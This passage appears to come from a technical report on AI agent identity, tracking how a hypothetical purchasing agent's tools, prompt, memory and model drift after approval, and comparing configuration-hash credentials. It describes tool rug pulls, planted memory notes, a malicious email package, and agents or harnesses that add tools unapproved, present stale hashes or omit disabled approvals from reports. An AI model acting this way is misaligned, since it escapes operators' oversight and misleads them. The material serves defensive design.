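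With checks at 09:00 and 10:00, the manufacturer would learn of the memory note after 54 minutes, the payment tool after 39 and the new model after 22. The average delay over all seven changes is about 31 minutes, close to the formula's 30. These delays apply if the operator moves the old certificate to the new machine at 09:52. If the restarted agent has to apply for a new certificate, the manufacturer can discover the earlier changes eight minutes sooner.

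At one 5,000-euro invoice a minute, purchasing-01 could spend 195,000 euros in the 39 minutes before anyone examined its new tool.

Stopping the agent may take longer than detecting the change. Suppose a certificate lasts 60 minutes, the agent renews it after 30, and the manufacturer adds a configuration check to each renewal. The manufacturer would then detect a change after 15 minutes on average. But if it refuses the renewal, the agent's current certificate is still valid for another 30 minutes. The agent could therefore go on authenticating for an average of 45 minutes after the change, and for 60 at most, unless someone blocks it by other means. Kasselman and colleagues present short-lived credentials as an alternative to explicit revocation, but relying on them alone leaves this delay.

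The formula also assumes that the change lasts until the next check. If the agent attaches a payment tool for six minutes and then removes it, an hourly check has only a one-in-ten chance of detecting the tool. An attacker who knows the schedule can also choose when to act, and a change made just after a check leaves nearly a full hour before the next one.

Checking every five minutes would cut the average delay to two and a half minutes. For 1,000 agents that means 12,000 checks an hour instead of 1,000, which computers can handle if the checks are simple comparisons. The manufacturer could also run a check whenever an employee edits the prompt or adds a tool. It can't run one in response to changes it doesn't hear about, such as an unannounced edit to a supplier's tool description.

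### Whether agents need something new

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is also considering how far existing standards can apply to AI agents. On 5 February 2026 it published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a project to demonstrate those standards on AI agents. The paper is mostly a request for advice on questions such as how AI agents differ from other software agents, how a company might identify them and which standards would need to be adapted. In *Who Is That Agent?*, the blogger shiwani42 highlights another of the paper's questions, whether an agent's identity should be fixed or depend on its task. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports over 600 formal responses to the concept paper.

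The project focuses on agents that a company runs itself. Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security* notes that the project doesn't aim to manage outside agents from untrusted sources, though later stages might. The manufacturer could use the project's results to manage purchasing-01, but they would be less help to a supplier that receives an order from an unfamiliar agent.

In August, *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026) drew on the responses to argue that most problems with agents are old ones. People share their passwords with agents, give them keys that never expire and let them reach far more data than they need. Fisher wants each agent to have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, linked to the person or system that operates it. The post names SPIFFE and OAuth as existing foundations and WIMSE as an emerging standard that builds on them. The second post in the series,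 *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), followed in October. Fisher had said it would set out principles for durable agent design.

Kasselman made a similar case to the WIMSE group in June. According to the IETF's *WIMSE Interim* (2026), he said that AI is software, that fear had created an illusion that everything is new, and that people tend to invent new "AI" protocols where existing ones would do. He and his co-authors wanted to find what was missing and standardise only that. Using existing protocols is also faster, because companies that already use SPIRE can give an agent a certificate right away, whereas a new protocol would take years to reach the payment services and suppliers that have to accept it.

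Participants mostly supported the work but had doubts about the text. Yaron Sheffer said it felt like a "shopping list of standards" and asked whether the WIMSE parts could work without OAuth. According to IETF notes from the July meeting, one participant opposed adoption at that stage because the draft mixed up definitions, and another doubted that every agent is a workload. This second doubt applies, for example, to agents on employees' laptops, which Fisher says often run under the employee's own account, with all of the employee's access. A SPIRE selector for that account would match the agent and any other program the employee had started.

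A different objection concerns agents that have a valid identity. One reader commented on Fisher's post, "The agent changes tools mid-run. The key is still the same." Another pointed out that every identity and permission can be valid while nobody knows whether the agent is still acting within the authority it originally received. Purchasing-01 is in this position once it has added the payment tool.

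Kasselman and colleagues partly address configuration changes through posture assessment, after which the manufacturer may refuse to renew the certificate or may issue a different one. Changing the agent's name after every edit would work poorly because the payment service would have to rewrite its rules several times a morning, and an investigator would have to piece together one agent's history from eight names. Asking a person to approve every change would have produced seven requests from purchasing-01 in 46 minutes, and Fisher warns that people who receive too many requests start to click "allow" without reading them.

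The manufacturer could keep the name stable and put a description of the current configuration beside it in the credential. A payment service could then accept the name and still refuse the payment because the tool list had changed. The two companies would have to agree on what the description contains and how to compute it, which the July draft leaves to them.

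## Tools, prompts and memory that change after approval

Attaching a description of purchasing-01's configuration to its credential would take work at both companies. Whether that work is worthwhile depends on how often configurations change and how much the changes affect an agent's behavior. Researchers have measured both, and two cases from 2025 show what can go wrong when an approval stays in effect after what it covers has changed.

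### How an agent finds its tools

An agent that uses the Model Context Protocol gets its list of tools from its suppliers while it runs. Under the current version of the standard, dated 28 July 2026, the harness sends each supplier's server a `tools/list` request. The server returns the definitions of all its tools, and the harness passes them to the model. When the model picks a tool, the harness sends a `tools/call` request with the tool's name and the chosen inputs, and the server runs whatever code it has under that name at the time. The call format in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) does not identify which version of the definition the model read.

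A server's tool list can change at any moment. A server that supports change notices should send one to every client that has subscribed to them (the client is the part of the harness that implements the protocol). The notice contains no details, so the client has to download the list again to find out what changed. Clients that haven't subscribed rely on a freshness period that comes with each list. In an example in Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026), this period is five minutes, but the server may change its tools before it ends.

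Suppose purchasing-01 has no subscription and downloads the invoice tool's definition at 09:12, with a freshness period of five minutes. The supplier edits the description at 09:14. The model works from the old text until 09:17 and gets the new text the next time the harness needs the list. Nothing in this exchange alerts the employee who approved the tool.

Model Context Protocol (2026) lists the opt-in subscription among the changes in the July revision. Older versions remain in use, and *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision* (2026) notes that the standard sets no date for retiring them. Some clients may also ignore the notices. Users of the code editor Cursor report this problem in the forum thread *MCP: notifications/tools/list_changed not acted on mid-session* and say they have to restart a session before new tools appear.

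### Consent to something that later changes

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) page on tools recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to refuse a tool call and that applications ask for confirmation before operations. It has no rule about asking again when the definition of an approved tool changes. MCP's *Security Best Practices* requires a client that offers one-click setup of a new server on the user's own machine to show the exact command and wait for approval. It has no matching rule for later changes to the server's tools.

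Security researchers call it a rug pull when a supplier wins approval for a harmless tool and then makes it harmful. *ETDI* (2025), a proposal for preventing this, gives the example of a wallpaper program that keeps its name and version number but starts searching the user's documents for financial information. Clients typically record that the user approved the tool but don't compare its current definition with the approved one. *MCP-38* (March 2026), a catalogue of threats to the protocol, reported that clients still did not alert users to changed definitions.

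One proposed addition to the standard would let clients compare a hash of each definition with an approved hash. According to *ADR-004*, a design note from the independent software project MCP Hangar, the proposal was still open on 1 May 2026. The July list of changes doesn't include it.

Cursor had a flaw of this kind. A software project could contain a settings file that listed MCP servers, each with a name and the command for starting it. Cursor asked the user to approve an entry once and tied the approval to the entry's name. Anyone able to edit the shared file could replace the command later, and Cursor would run the new command without asking whenever the user opened the project. *CVE-2025-54136* (Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu, 2025) describes a demonstration that used the flaw to gain lasting access to a machine. The researchers reported the flaw on 16 July 2025, and Cursor released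 a fix on 29 July. Any change to an entry, even an extra space, now requires fresh approval.

That check covers the entry in the settings file, so Cursor has no change to detect if the entry stays the same but the program it starts is different. Something similar happened in September 2025 with postmark-mcp, a package that let AI agents send email. Its developer had copied a legitimate program. The Hacker News (2025) reported that version 1.0.16 added a line of code that sent the developer a hidden copy of every email. OSV's public malware record *MAL-2025-47604* (2025) also dates the malicious behaviour to that version.

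The security company Koi, which discovered the change, said the package was downloaded 1,500 times a week and that the emails at risk included password resets and invoices. The Hacker News reported 1,643 downloads in total. Neither number measures how many people lost data, because a user can download a package several times or install it without sending any email.

The postmark-mcp code added the hidden copy after the agent had written the email, so the agent could read the same description, choose the same recipient and write the same message as before. A person who checked the recipient and text before each email was sent would have seen nothing wrong. Similarly, if purchasing-01's invoice supplier had changed only its code at 09:14, and not the description, the manufacturer would have had no changed text to find.

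### How often tools change

The official MCP registry is a public directory where anyone can list a server. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, collected all 21,643 entries and their earlier versions in August 2026. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one version, 51.1% had changed their description, software packages or network address. In 40.6%, the description or destination had changed at least once while every identifier stayed the same. Kraishan also found 370 servers that had moved to a different host under the same name. He expects most of these moves were routine, but someone who had taken over a server would leave the same trace.

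*Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) followed the same registry for 89 days and found much less change. Within 30 days, 11.9% of entries changed in some way and 3.3% changed their description. The studies differ mainly in which servers they cover and for how long. Kraishan's 51.1% excludes servers that never published a second version and covers up to eleven months. As a share of all registered servers, the figure is about 21%.

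Changes are also very uneven. Three quarters of the servers that Bharti observed repeatedly never changed, while the most active 5% accounted for 61% of all changes. This makes the daily rate misleading. On a typical day, 1.47% of entries changed. If each change affected a different server, the share changed after 30 days would be

1 − (1 − 0.0147)^30 ≈ 36%,

which is three times what Bharti measured. An operator who estimates its workload this way will expect far too many suppliers to change and may overlook the few that change constantly.

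Neither study covers tool definitions, because the registry does not store them. Its descriptions summarize a whole server in up to 100 characters, and the model may never see them. *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examined the tools themselves in 9,273 published versions of 515 servers. By the latest versions, developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and removed another 22.1%.

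Few of these changes appear to be attacks. Kraishan scanned the source code of 14,353 servers for hidden instructions in tool descriptions and found none, although a well-disguised instruction could have escaped the scan. For a company like the manufacturer, the more common problem is probably a legitimate update that changes how its agent works.

### What an honest update can do

Liu and colleagues tested this by having an AI model revise 123 servers the way developers do, over up to five rounds, while keeping the original functions working. Twelve models then attempted 201 tasks with the original and revised tools, and another model scored the results from 1 to 10. The average score of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 fell from 7.23 to 6.24, a drop of 13.7%. The score of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell 14.4%, but that of Claude Opus 4.6 fell only about 5%. Some weaker models' scores hardly changed because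 they did badly with both sets of tools.

One task was to find morning trains from Beijing to Shanghai. With the original tool, the agent entered the two cities and got every train between them. In the revised tool, the description of the departure field mentioned another tool for looking up station codes. The agent looked up two codes and searched only between those two stations. Its score fell from a perfect mark to 5, even though the tool could still search by city.

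For the three strongest models, adding a tool lowered the score by an average of 0.96 points, rewriting a tool's description lowered it by 0.81, and removing a tool lowered it by only 0.13. A longer list of tools gives the model more ways to go wrong, and the extra errors were mostly in planning and interpreting results.

These figures come from simulated updates, and a smaller test with real updates suggests the opposite effect. On 86 tasks with 50 real servers, GPT-5.4 scored 7.56 with the current versions and 6.63 with older ones. If the older tools produced the lower scores, the developers' updates had helped, although Liu and colleagues treat this result as confirmation of their main one. Together, the tests suggest that updates can raise or lower a strong model's score by roughly 4% to 14%. The tests compare separate runs, each with one fixed set of tools, so they don't show what happens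 when a description changes halfway through a task, as it does for purchasing-01.

### Prompts and instruction files

Companies rarely publish their system prompts, but many programmers publish similar instructions for programming agents. The agents read these from a file stored with a project's code, often named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, and the project's history records every edit.

*Context Engineering for AI Agents in Open-Source Software* (2025) examined 155 AGENTS.md files. Half had never changed, 23% had changed once, and 6% had at least ten recorded edits. Across the 1,776 files in *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* (2026), the number of instructions rose by an average of about 220% between the first and last versions, while average instruction length rose by only 5%. In a sample of 100 edits to such files, *Agent READMEs* (2025) found that 92 added, corrected or deleted instructions.

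One person usually makes most of these edits. *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files* (2026) found that the leading author's share of an AGENTS.md file averaged 96%. Colleagues may still review the changes, but this suggests that in many projects only one person knows the file well.

Attackers can edit such files too. MITRE, an American non-profit that catalogues methods of attack, describes this in *Modify AI Agent Configuration*. The entry covers changes to system prompts, knowledge sources and tool settings, as well as switching off safeguards such as the need for human approval. The changes remain after one agent stops and affect every agent that shares the file. If purchasing-01 shared its file with nineteen other agents, one edit at 09:30 would affect all twenty. The entry doesn't estimate how often attackers use this method or how often it works.

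### Memory that outlasts a prompt

An operator who regrets a prompt edit can restore the old text, but any notes the agent wrote while following the new text stay in memory. *Layered Mutability* (Tallam, 2026) tested what happens after such a reversal, using gpt-4.1-mini, an older and fairly small OpenAI model.

The model's prompt initially included a self-description that emphasised care and uncertainty. Tallam replaced this description with one that favoured quick, decisive answers. In some runs the agent also stored memories from sessions in which users repeatedly rewarded speed and confidence. The model then answered five test questions, including how to handle a suspicious payment and whether to approve a supplier's contract. A second model scored how strongly the answers showed the decisive style.

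| Self-description | Memories | Decisive-style score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 2.0 |
| Edited | None | 7.0 |
| Edited | Stored during training sessions | 7.0 |
| Original, restored after the sessions | Kept | 5.4 |

Restoring the original text removed less than a third of the shift. The share that remained was

(5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68.

Tallam concludes that undoing a visible change may not undo its effects. The first and last rows of the table have the same self-description, so the stored memories account for the 3.4-point difference between them. That is a large effect for notes that the prompt's author may never have read. But the users in the training sessions had asked for quick answers, and many operators want an agent to remember its users' wishes.

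The experiment used only one model and five questions, and it scored written answers rather than completed payments. The result makes it plausible that the note purchasing-01 took from a supplier's page at 09:06 could influence later orders. But the experiment had no attacker, so it doesn't show how often deliberately planting such a note would work.

### What the defences cost

Pinning is the simplest defence. The operator installs one exact version of a tool and doesn't accept a newer one until somebody has reviewed it. Anyone who had pinned postmark-mcp at a version before 1.0.16 would have been safe from the hidden copies. But pinning delays security fixes, and someone has to review every update.

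It also works only for software that the operator runs itself. The invoice tool runs on the supplier's server, so the manufacturer can pin little more than its address and the text of its definition. Addresses can be unreliable too. *Exposed by Design* (2026) found that 193 of 464 MCP servers on the open internet were unreachable three days later, probably because many had been set up for a single job. A commercial supplier's address should be more stable, but a strict rule would still block purchasing-01 whenever the supplier moved to another host.

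An Internet-Draft on the IETF's site proposes that authors sign their tool definitions and that clients verify and pin them. Clients could then detect whether an outsider had altered the invoice tool's description on its way to the agent. But the supplier could still sign a worse description at 09:14, and the developer of postmark-mcp could have signed the malicious version. Suppliers would also have to manage signing keys, and they would gain little from signing until clients checked the signatures.

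Requiring approval for changes covers both honest and dishonest suppliers, as long as someone can see the change. For prompts, AWS's *AGENTOPS02-BP02 Implement configuration drift detection and remediation* recommends the same review as for computer code, with a written justification and sign-off, and warns against treating prompt edits as low-risk. Review takes staff time. Suppose the manufacturer uses 50 servers that change at the rate Bharti observed. It would have about five changed entries a week to review, or one every ten days if it looked only at descriptions. One employee could manage that, but reviewing every note that a busy agent writes to memory would take far longer, and reviewers would soon start clicking "allow" without reading, as Fisher warns.

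Drift alarms take less attention because a program stores the approved configuration, compares the current one with it, and alerts someone if they differ. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* describes a program that sits between agents and their tools and scans for changed tool definitions. AWS recommends regular snapshots, which can reveal a temporary setting that somebody forgot to reverse. An agent's credential can also depend on this comparison if its certificate contains a manifest hash.

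Checking only the suppliers that have changed most in the past saves effort but misses many changes. Bharti found that rechecking the top 5% caught only about 20% of the previously known servers whose descriptions then changed. It missed all newly listed servers because they had no history. Bharti recommends storing a hash of every description, reviewing the text when the hash changes, and occasionally checking the whole list. For the entire registry of about 19,000 servers, this would mean about 39 reviews a day.

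Hashes can also cause false alarms. One of Bharti's programs removed spaces at the ends of descriptions before computing their hashes and another did not, so 34 of 781 descriptions wrongly appeared to be out of date. An alarm also doesn't stop the agent. If the manufacturer learns at 09:22 that purchasing-01 has a payment tool, someone still has to decide whether to withdraw its access.

### Which of the seven changes alter what an agent does

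The experiments by Tallam and by Liu and colleagues tested changes similar to five of purchasing-01's seven. The model comparison in the table uses scores that Liu and colleagues recorded for two OpenAI models with the same original tools.

| Change | Closest comparison | Measured difference |
|---|---|---|
| 09:06 memory note | Stored memories with the same self-description (Tallam) | Decisive-style score rises from 2.0 to 5.4 |
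| 09:14 tool description | Rewritten tool description (Liu and colleagues) | Task score falls by 0.81 points |
| 09:21 payment tool | Added tool (Liu and colleagues) | Task score falls by 0.96 points |
| 09:30 prompt edit | Edited self-description, no memories (Tallam) | Decisive-style score rises from 2.0 to 7.0 |
| 09:38 new model version | GPT-5.4 instead of GPT-5.1 (Liu and colleagues) | Task score rises from 6.28 to 7.23 |
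| 09:45 sub-agent | Not tested in either study | None |
| 09:52 restart elsewhere | Not tested in either study | None |

The two kinds of score aren't comparable, so the table can't rank a prompt edit against a new tool. Tallam also chose an edit meant to change the agent's style, and correcting a typo in purchasing-01's prompt would presumably have a much smaller effect. A lower task score also doesn't show whether an agent would choose another supplier or pay too much.

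No experiment is needed to show that the payment tool matters, because purchasing-01 couldn't spend money without it. The restart is the change least likely to affect the agent's decisions, because the new machine sends the model the same log the old one would have sent.

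## Credentials computed from the agent's configuration

An agent's credential can depend on its configuration. Before the agent starts, its operator lists the agent's parts in a manifest and computes a hash of the list. An authority then puts this hash into a signed credential. When the agent asks for access, software recomputes the hash from the parts currently in use. If the hashes differ, the agent doesn't get access, even though its name, key and signature are still valid.

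The manifest for purchasing-01 at 09:20 might look like this, with invented hashes for the individual tools:

```
invoice-reader    version 3.1   hash a41f…   may read invoices
supplier-search   version 1.8   hash 09c7…   may search
```

At 09:22, after the agent has added the payment tool, the list has a third line:

```
invoice-reader    version 3.1   hash a41f…   may read invoices
payments          version 2.0   hash e5d2…   may pay invoices
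supplier-search   version 1.8   hash 09c7…   may search
```

The two lists have different hashes. If the credential contains the hash of the shorter list, purchasing-01 fails the check until somebody approves the longer list or removes the payment tool.

The lists are in alphabetical order because the same tools in a different order would produce a different hash. Different spacing or line endings would also change the hash, so each design needs a canonical form, meaning one exact way to write the list. *AgentHub* (2025), a proposed public registry of agents, converts each manifest to such a form on publication and stores it under its hash.

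A single hash shows that something has changed but not what. *Stronger Judges Do Not See More* (2026) therefore uses one hash for each component, including the model, the system prompt, the tool definitions and the collection of documents the agent searches. An employee who received an alert could then see, for example, that the tools had changed but the prompt had not.

Three designs build credentials in this way, but they put different parts of the agent into the hash.

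### Agentic JWT

JSON Web Tokens (JWTs) are a common format for access tokens. *Agentic JWT* (Goswami, 2025) proposes adding a hash of the agent to them, and *Secure Intent Protocol* (Goswami, 2026), an Internet-Draft, gives the details. The hash covers the agent's ID, its system prompt, and each tool's name, description and inputs. It can also cover settings such as the model's name.

The operator first registers the agent with the server that issues tokens. The server computes the hash from the submitted configuration and stores it. Whenever purchasing-01 needs a token, a small library inside its program, called the shim, computes the current hash and sends it with the request. If this hash matches the latest registered one, the server issues a token that typically lasts five minutes. Otherwise the server returns the error `agent_checksum_mismatch`, and the operator has to register the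 new configuration.

Purchasing-01 would therefore be unable to get a token for its first payment after 09:21. The prompt edit at 09:30 could take longer to have an effect. If the operator has registered the payment tool by then and the agent obtained a payment token at 09:29, the agent could keep paying under the new prompt until 09:34, unless the server cancelled the token.

By default, the hash includes a tool's definition but not its code. An operator can choose a "deep" hash for a tool, which adds the source code without its comments and formatting. A deep hash of postmark-mcp would have changed when its developer added the line that copied every email. A deep hash wouldn't help with the invoice tool, because that tool's code runs on the supplier's server.

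The shim also hashes only the prompt template, which has gaps for text such as a user's request or a tool's results. An attacker's instructions can enter through those gaps without changing the hash. Goswami proposes rules for what may fill them, but acknowledges that the approach still needs testing in a range of real situations.

The draft's written procedure and sample code use different field names and format the list differently, so a programmer who followed the procedure and one who followed the code would get different hashes for the same agent. The server is supposed to reject duplicate hashes to stop impostors, but the hash includes the agent's ID, so an impostor that copied everything else and registered under a new ID would have a new hash. The server could also reject an operator who reversed the 09:30 prompt edit, because the old configuration's hash might still be on file.

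Goswami reports that a prototype blocked every attack tried on it, but leaves the full results to a later paper. According to the draft, the checks add about 4.3% to the time a server takes to issue a token.

### Binding Agent ID

*Binding Agent ID*, or BAID (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), is the project that mdproctor considered and rejected for a reputation system. It combines a cryptographic fingerprint of the agent's program, a hash of its profile, its owner's ID and a readable name into an identifier. The profile describes the owner and the agent's capabilities, limits and settings. A blockchain stores the identifier, and the owner can update the agent's record there.

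In Agentic JWT the agent's own software reports the hash. BAID requires a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a program ran correctly without revealing its private inputs. The agent produces these proofs in three phases:

1. It proves that the face in front of the camera matches the owner's stored face data.
2. It proves that the hash of its local profile matches the one on the blockchain.
3. For each turn of the task, it proves that the registered program took the previous state, the model's reply and the tool's result, and correctly computed the next state.

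Each proof also verifies the one before it, so nobody can remove or reorder turns. Another technique shows that a reply came from the named server, such as the model provider's.

Face recognition suits a personal assistant better than it suits purchasing-01. In the paper's example, the agent belongs to a shop's sales division rather than to one person. A company would have to choose an employee whose face would be scanned, and that employee might have to be present whenever the agent authenticated.

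Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, objects that an agent can find a new tool through MCP without any change to its program, so the program's fingerprint stays the same. This is a serious gap, although the objection leaves out the profile. If the manufacturer listed every permitted tool in purchasing-01's profile, adding the payment tool would change the profile's hash. But Lin and colleagues don't require a full tool list, and a program that accepts new tools while running could use one the profile doesn't mention.

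Creating the proofs is also slow. On an Apple M1 computer, a task of three turns needed about 163 seconds of processing, almost all of it to create proofs. The underlying program ran for 73 milliseconds. At roughly 39 seconds a turn, 100 turns would take more than an hour, which is longer than purchasing-01's whole morning. Checking is much faster for the other party, taking 93 milliseconds for the proof after the third turn.

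### Zhou's capability-bound certificates

Zhou's design turns the capability test into a certificate. It extends X.509, the standard certificate format, with information about what the agent can do. A certificate for purchasing-01 would have these fields:

| Field | Content for purchasing-01 |
|---|---|
| Identifier | The agent's name |
| Parent | The manufacturer, which issued the certificate |
| Public key | The key for checking the agent's signatures |
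| Model | Provider, model name and version |
| Skills manifest | The agent's tools |
| Trust constraints | Highest level of access, permitted depth of sub-agents, allowed models and maximum request rate |
| Reproducibility commitment | How closely a repeat run should match the original |
| Start and end | 09:00 and 10:00 |
| Signature | The manufacturer's signature on all of the above |

The manifest has one entry for each tool. If *s* is the tool's identifier, *v* its version, *h* its own hash and *P* its permissions, the manifest hash for *n* tools is

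H(cert) = SHA-256(canonical({(*s*₁, *v*₁, *h*₁, *P*₁), …, (*s*ₙ, *v*ₙ, *h*ₙ, *P*ₙ)})).

The hash *h* covers the source code of an open-source tool, or the public description (name, version and input format) of a closed one. Software computes H(*t*) in the same way from the tools the agent has at time *t*. The agent may have access only if H(*t*) = H(cert).

When the agent requests access, the verifier goes through four phases:

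1. It checks the signatures back to a trusted authority, and checks that no certificate in the chain grants more than the one above it.
2. It hashes the agent's current tools and compares the result with the certificate.
3. It checks that the agent's level of access is high enough for the request.
4. It checks that nobody has revoked the certificate.

The model has its own field and is not part of the manifest hash. None of the four phases compares the model with that field, although Zhou's prototype does.

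Zhou's formal statement of the rule is stricter than the procedure, because it denies access permanently once the hashes have differed. The procedure compares only the current tools, so if purchasing-01 added the payment tool at 09:21 and removed it at 09:27, it would pass again at 09:28 unless somebody had revoked its certificate.

### Which of the seven changes alter the hash

The table compares the agent just before and just after each change. The Agentic JWT entries are based on the default treatment of tools, and the BAID entries refer to the program's fingerprint and the profile hash.

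| Change | Agentic JWT | BAID | Zhou's manifest hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:06 memory note | Same | Same | Same |
| 09:14 tool description | Different | Different only if the profile includes it | Different only if the supplier's public description includes that text |
| 09:21 payment tool | Different | Different only if the profile lists tools | Different |
| 09:30 prompt edit | Different | Different only if the prompt is in the program or profile | Same |
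| 09:38 new model version | Different if the settings name the version | Different only if the profile names it | Same, but the certificate's model field is out of date |
| 09:45 sub-agent | Same | Same | Same |
| 09:52 restart elsewhere | Same | Same | Same |

Under Agentic JWT, the operator might have to re-register purchasing-01 four times in 24 minutes. Zhou's design would require two new certificates, one for the payment tool and one for the model, and perhaps a third for the altered description. BAID might not require any update.

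The 09:38 result depends on the model's name changing. If the operator had chosen a name ending in "latest", the provider could have replaced the model behind it without changing any hash.

Starting a sub-agent doesn't change any of the hashes, but Agentic JWT and Zhou's design require the sub-agent to have its own registration or certificate. The memory note doesn't change any of the hashes either. BAID's chain of proofs commits to the text the agent read, so an investigator could later confirm a copy of it, but the note wouldn't stop the agent from authenticating.

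### What Zhou tested

Zhou lists twelve attacks and reports how the whole system responds to each. The system also includes limits on sub-agents, a signed log of interactions and a check that repeats the model's work.

| Attack | Result | Main defence |
|---|---|---|
| Agent gains a tool without approval | Prevented | Manifest hash |
| Someone replaces a tool's code under the same name | Prevented | Manifest hash |
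| Someone substitutes another model | Detected | Certificate signature |
| Agent gives a sub-agent more access than it has | Prevented | Trust constraints |
| Someone forges a chain of certificates | Prevented | Certificate signatures |
| Agents delegate too many levels deep | Prevented | Trust constraints |
| Low-access agents pool their credentials | Prevented | Separate check of each agent |
| Someone alters the log | Detected | Linked, signed log |
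| Agents blame each other for an error | Resolved | Signatures from both sides |
| Retrieved text plants false information | Traced afterwards | Log |
| Planted instructions spread through several agents | Traced afterwards | Log |
| Agent's output contains a harmful link | Detected | Repeat run |

The manifest hash itself stops only two of the twelve, the unapproved tool and the replaced code. It is meant to detect those changes, and Zhou's comparison systems, which used OAuth or ordinary activity logs, missed both.

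The table's results for the first nine attacks come from automated tests of the program. Zhou says these tests show that the algorithms work correctly, not that they would withstand a real attacker. A more realistic trial used five agents and live calls to Claude models. The system detected all seven attacks that Zhou staged in this trial and raised no false alarms in 90 ordinary runs. In one of the seven, a model substitution, the certificate named Claude Sonnet 4 but the agent was using Claude Haiku 4.5.

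The checks are fast. On an Apple M2 computer, verifying a chain of certificates took about 97 microseconds, and hashing a manifest of ten tools took about 5 microseconds. With a log entry for each call, the system added about 0.6 milliseconds to tool calls that usually take 50 to 500 milliseconds.

The basic version requires the agent to show the verifier its full tool list. A supplier could learn from this which accounting software the manufacturer uses, or what limits it sets on its agents. Zhou's privacy-preserving version uses BBS+ signatures, which let an agent prove that its certificate is valid while revealing only selected fields. Verification takes 13.8 milliseconds, about 142 times as long as in the basic version, but this is still short compared with most tool calls.

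Zhou also claims a large speed advantage over BAID, putting BAID's proofs at about 120 seconds each. For that figure, Zhou assumes that BAID proves the language model's entire calculation. But in the system Lin and colleagues describe, the model runs on a remote service, and BAID proves only what the agent's program did with the model's reply. They measured 15 to 40 seconds per proof.

### Should a memory write cancel a credential?

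Zhou's design separates an agent's capabilities from its context. The model receives both tool definitions and user messages as text, but the harness treats them differently because it executes only calls to tools the agent has. Zhou argues that changes to tools are rare and should require new approval, while context changes with every interaction and should be logged.

Under this rule, a memory write doesn't cancel a credential. This makes practical sense because Purchasing-01 may write dozens of notes a day, most of them about delivery times and discounts. If each one invalidated its certificate, the agent would spend much of the day waiting for approval.

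But someone who controls the context can do a lot of damage with approved tools. Suppose the note from 09:06 gives a thief's bank account as a supplier's new one. Once the manufacturer has approved the payment tool, purchasing-01 can pay the thief without any change to its tools, and H(*t*) still equals H(cert). Two of Zhou's twelve attacks work this way, and the system can only trace them afterwards. In the recorded attacks that Zhou cites, planted text succeeded every time against agents without defences.

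Leaving the system prompt out of the credential causes problems, and so does including it. Zhou's manifest leaves it out, so an operator could delete "never pay a new account without asking" at 09:30 and the certificate would remain valid. Goswami's hash would change after that deletion, but it would also change if the operator corrected a spelling mistake.

A closed tool's capabilities are hard to certify because Zhou's certificate covers only the tool's public description. The invoice tool's supplier could start copying every invoice to a competitor without changing that description. Zhou suggests repeating past work and comparing the results, but this can miss the copying because the tool can still return the same answers as before.

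Some tools also let an agent do almost anything. An agent that can run arbitrary code could write its own program to contact the payment service, even if its manifest lists no payment tool. Zhou acknowledges that for such tools the certificate records the capability but doesn't limit how the agent might use it, and recommends either a restricted environment or constant monitoring.

The separation is still a sensible way to decide when a credential should lapse, as long as nobody takes a valid credential to mean that the agent is behaving well. Narrow permissions also help. If the payment tool's permission allowed payments only to bank accounts in the manufacturer's own records, and the payment service enforced that limit, the false note at 09:06 could not result in a payment to the thief. To pay a new account, someone would have to change those records, which the agent couldn't do by writing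 itself a note.

### Approving the same agent again and again

Zhou estimates that an agent with ten tools, each updated weekly, would need about 520 certificate operations a year. Each operation takes under 100 microseconds, so the computing time is negligible. But Zhou also requires a person or organisation to explicitly approve every change in capability. If an employee spent ten minutes on each update, the updates would take about 87 hours a year for one agent.

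It may be too pessimistic to assume weekly updates. At the rate Bharti measured in the public MCP registry, ten suppliers would produce about 14 changed entries a year, although the registry wouldn't show some changes to the tools themselves.

Zhou suggests two ways to reduce the work: certificates that renew automatically and entries that accept a range of versions. Accepting a range weakens the check considerably. An entry such as `web_search@^2.0` would normally cover every later release before version 3, and a similar entry for postmark-mcp, `^1.0`, would have accepted the malicious version 1.0.16.

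Goswami proposes making registration an automatic part of installing new software. That works well if someone has already reviewed the software. But if the process registers whatever it finds, purchasing-01 could add a payment tool at 09:21 and have an approved hash for it a minute later without anyone having decided to approve it. The draft does require access controls on registration, and its reference software accepts only an administrator's token. The manufacturer would have to keep that token away from the agent.

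Another option is to approve each tool separately. In *InterSAGE* (2026), a protocol for agents from different organisations, every tool has its own signed credential tied to one agent. Purchasing-01 could then add a payment tool and keep its credentials for searching and reading invoices. The payment service would ask only for the credential that covers payments. Removing a tool would also leave the other credentials valid, whereas under Zhou's rule an agent that gives up a tool fails the check even though it can now do less. But separate credentials don't show what else an agent can do, so a supplier that wanted to exclude agents able to run arbitrary code would still need a complete list of each agent's tools.

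### Who reports the configuration

A matching hash is useful only if it was computed from the configuration of the agent that is running. A dishonest operator, or an attacker who had taken over the harness, could keep a copy of the approved tool list and hash that copy at every check. Zhou assumes that attackers may take over agents, but the four-phase procedure starts from a list of current tools and has no step to establish where the list came from.

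Agentic JWT relies on the shim for this. Goswami classifies the rest of the agent's application as untrusted and the shim as trusted, although both run in the same process. The shim can send a hash of its own code so that the server can detect tampering, but a replacement shim could send the published hash of the genuine one. The agent's hash may also be out of date. The draft requires a fresh calculation before each token request, but in one passage of the paper the shim seems to retrieve a hash it calculated when the program started. In that case, purchasing-01 could add the payment tool at 09:21 and still present its 09:00 hash.

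The simulation in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) has the same limitation. It compares the model, tools and system prompt with approved versions before an agent runs, but it does so inside the same process. The paper notes that a signature would add nothing because no separate party makes the measurement. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) warns that an agent that can switch off an approval could also omit that change from its own report. It recommends recording changes where they take effect and comparing the record with independent observations.

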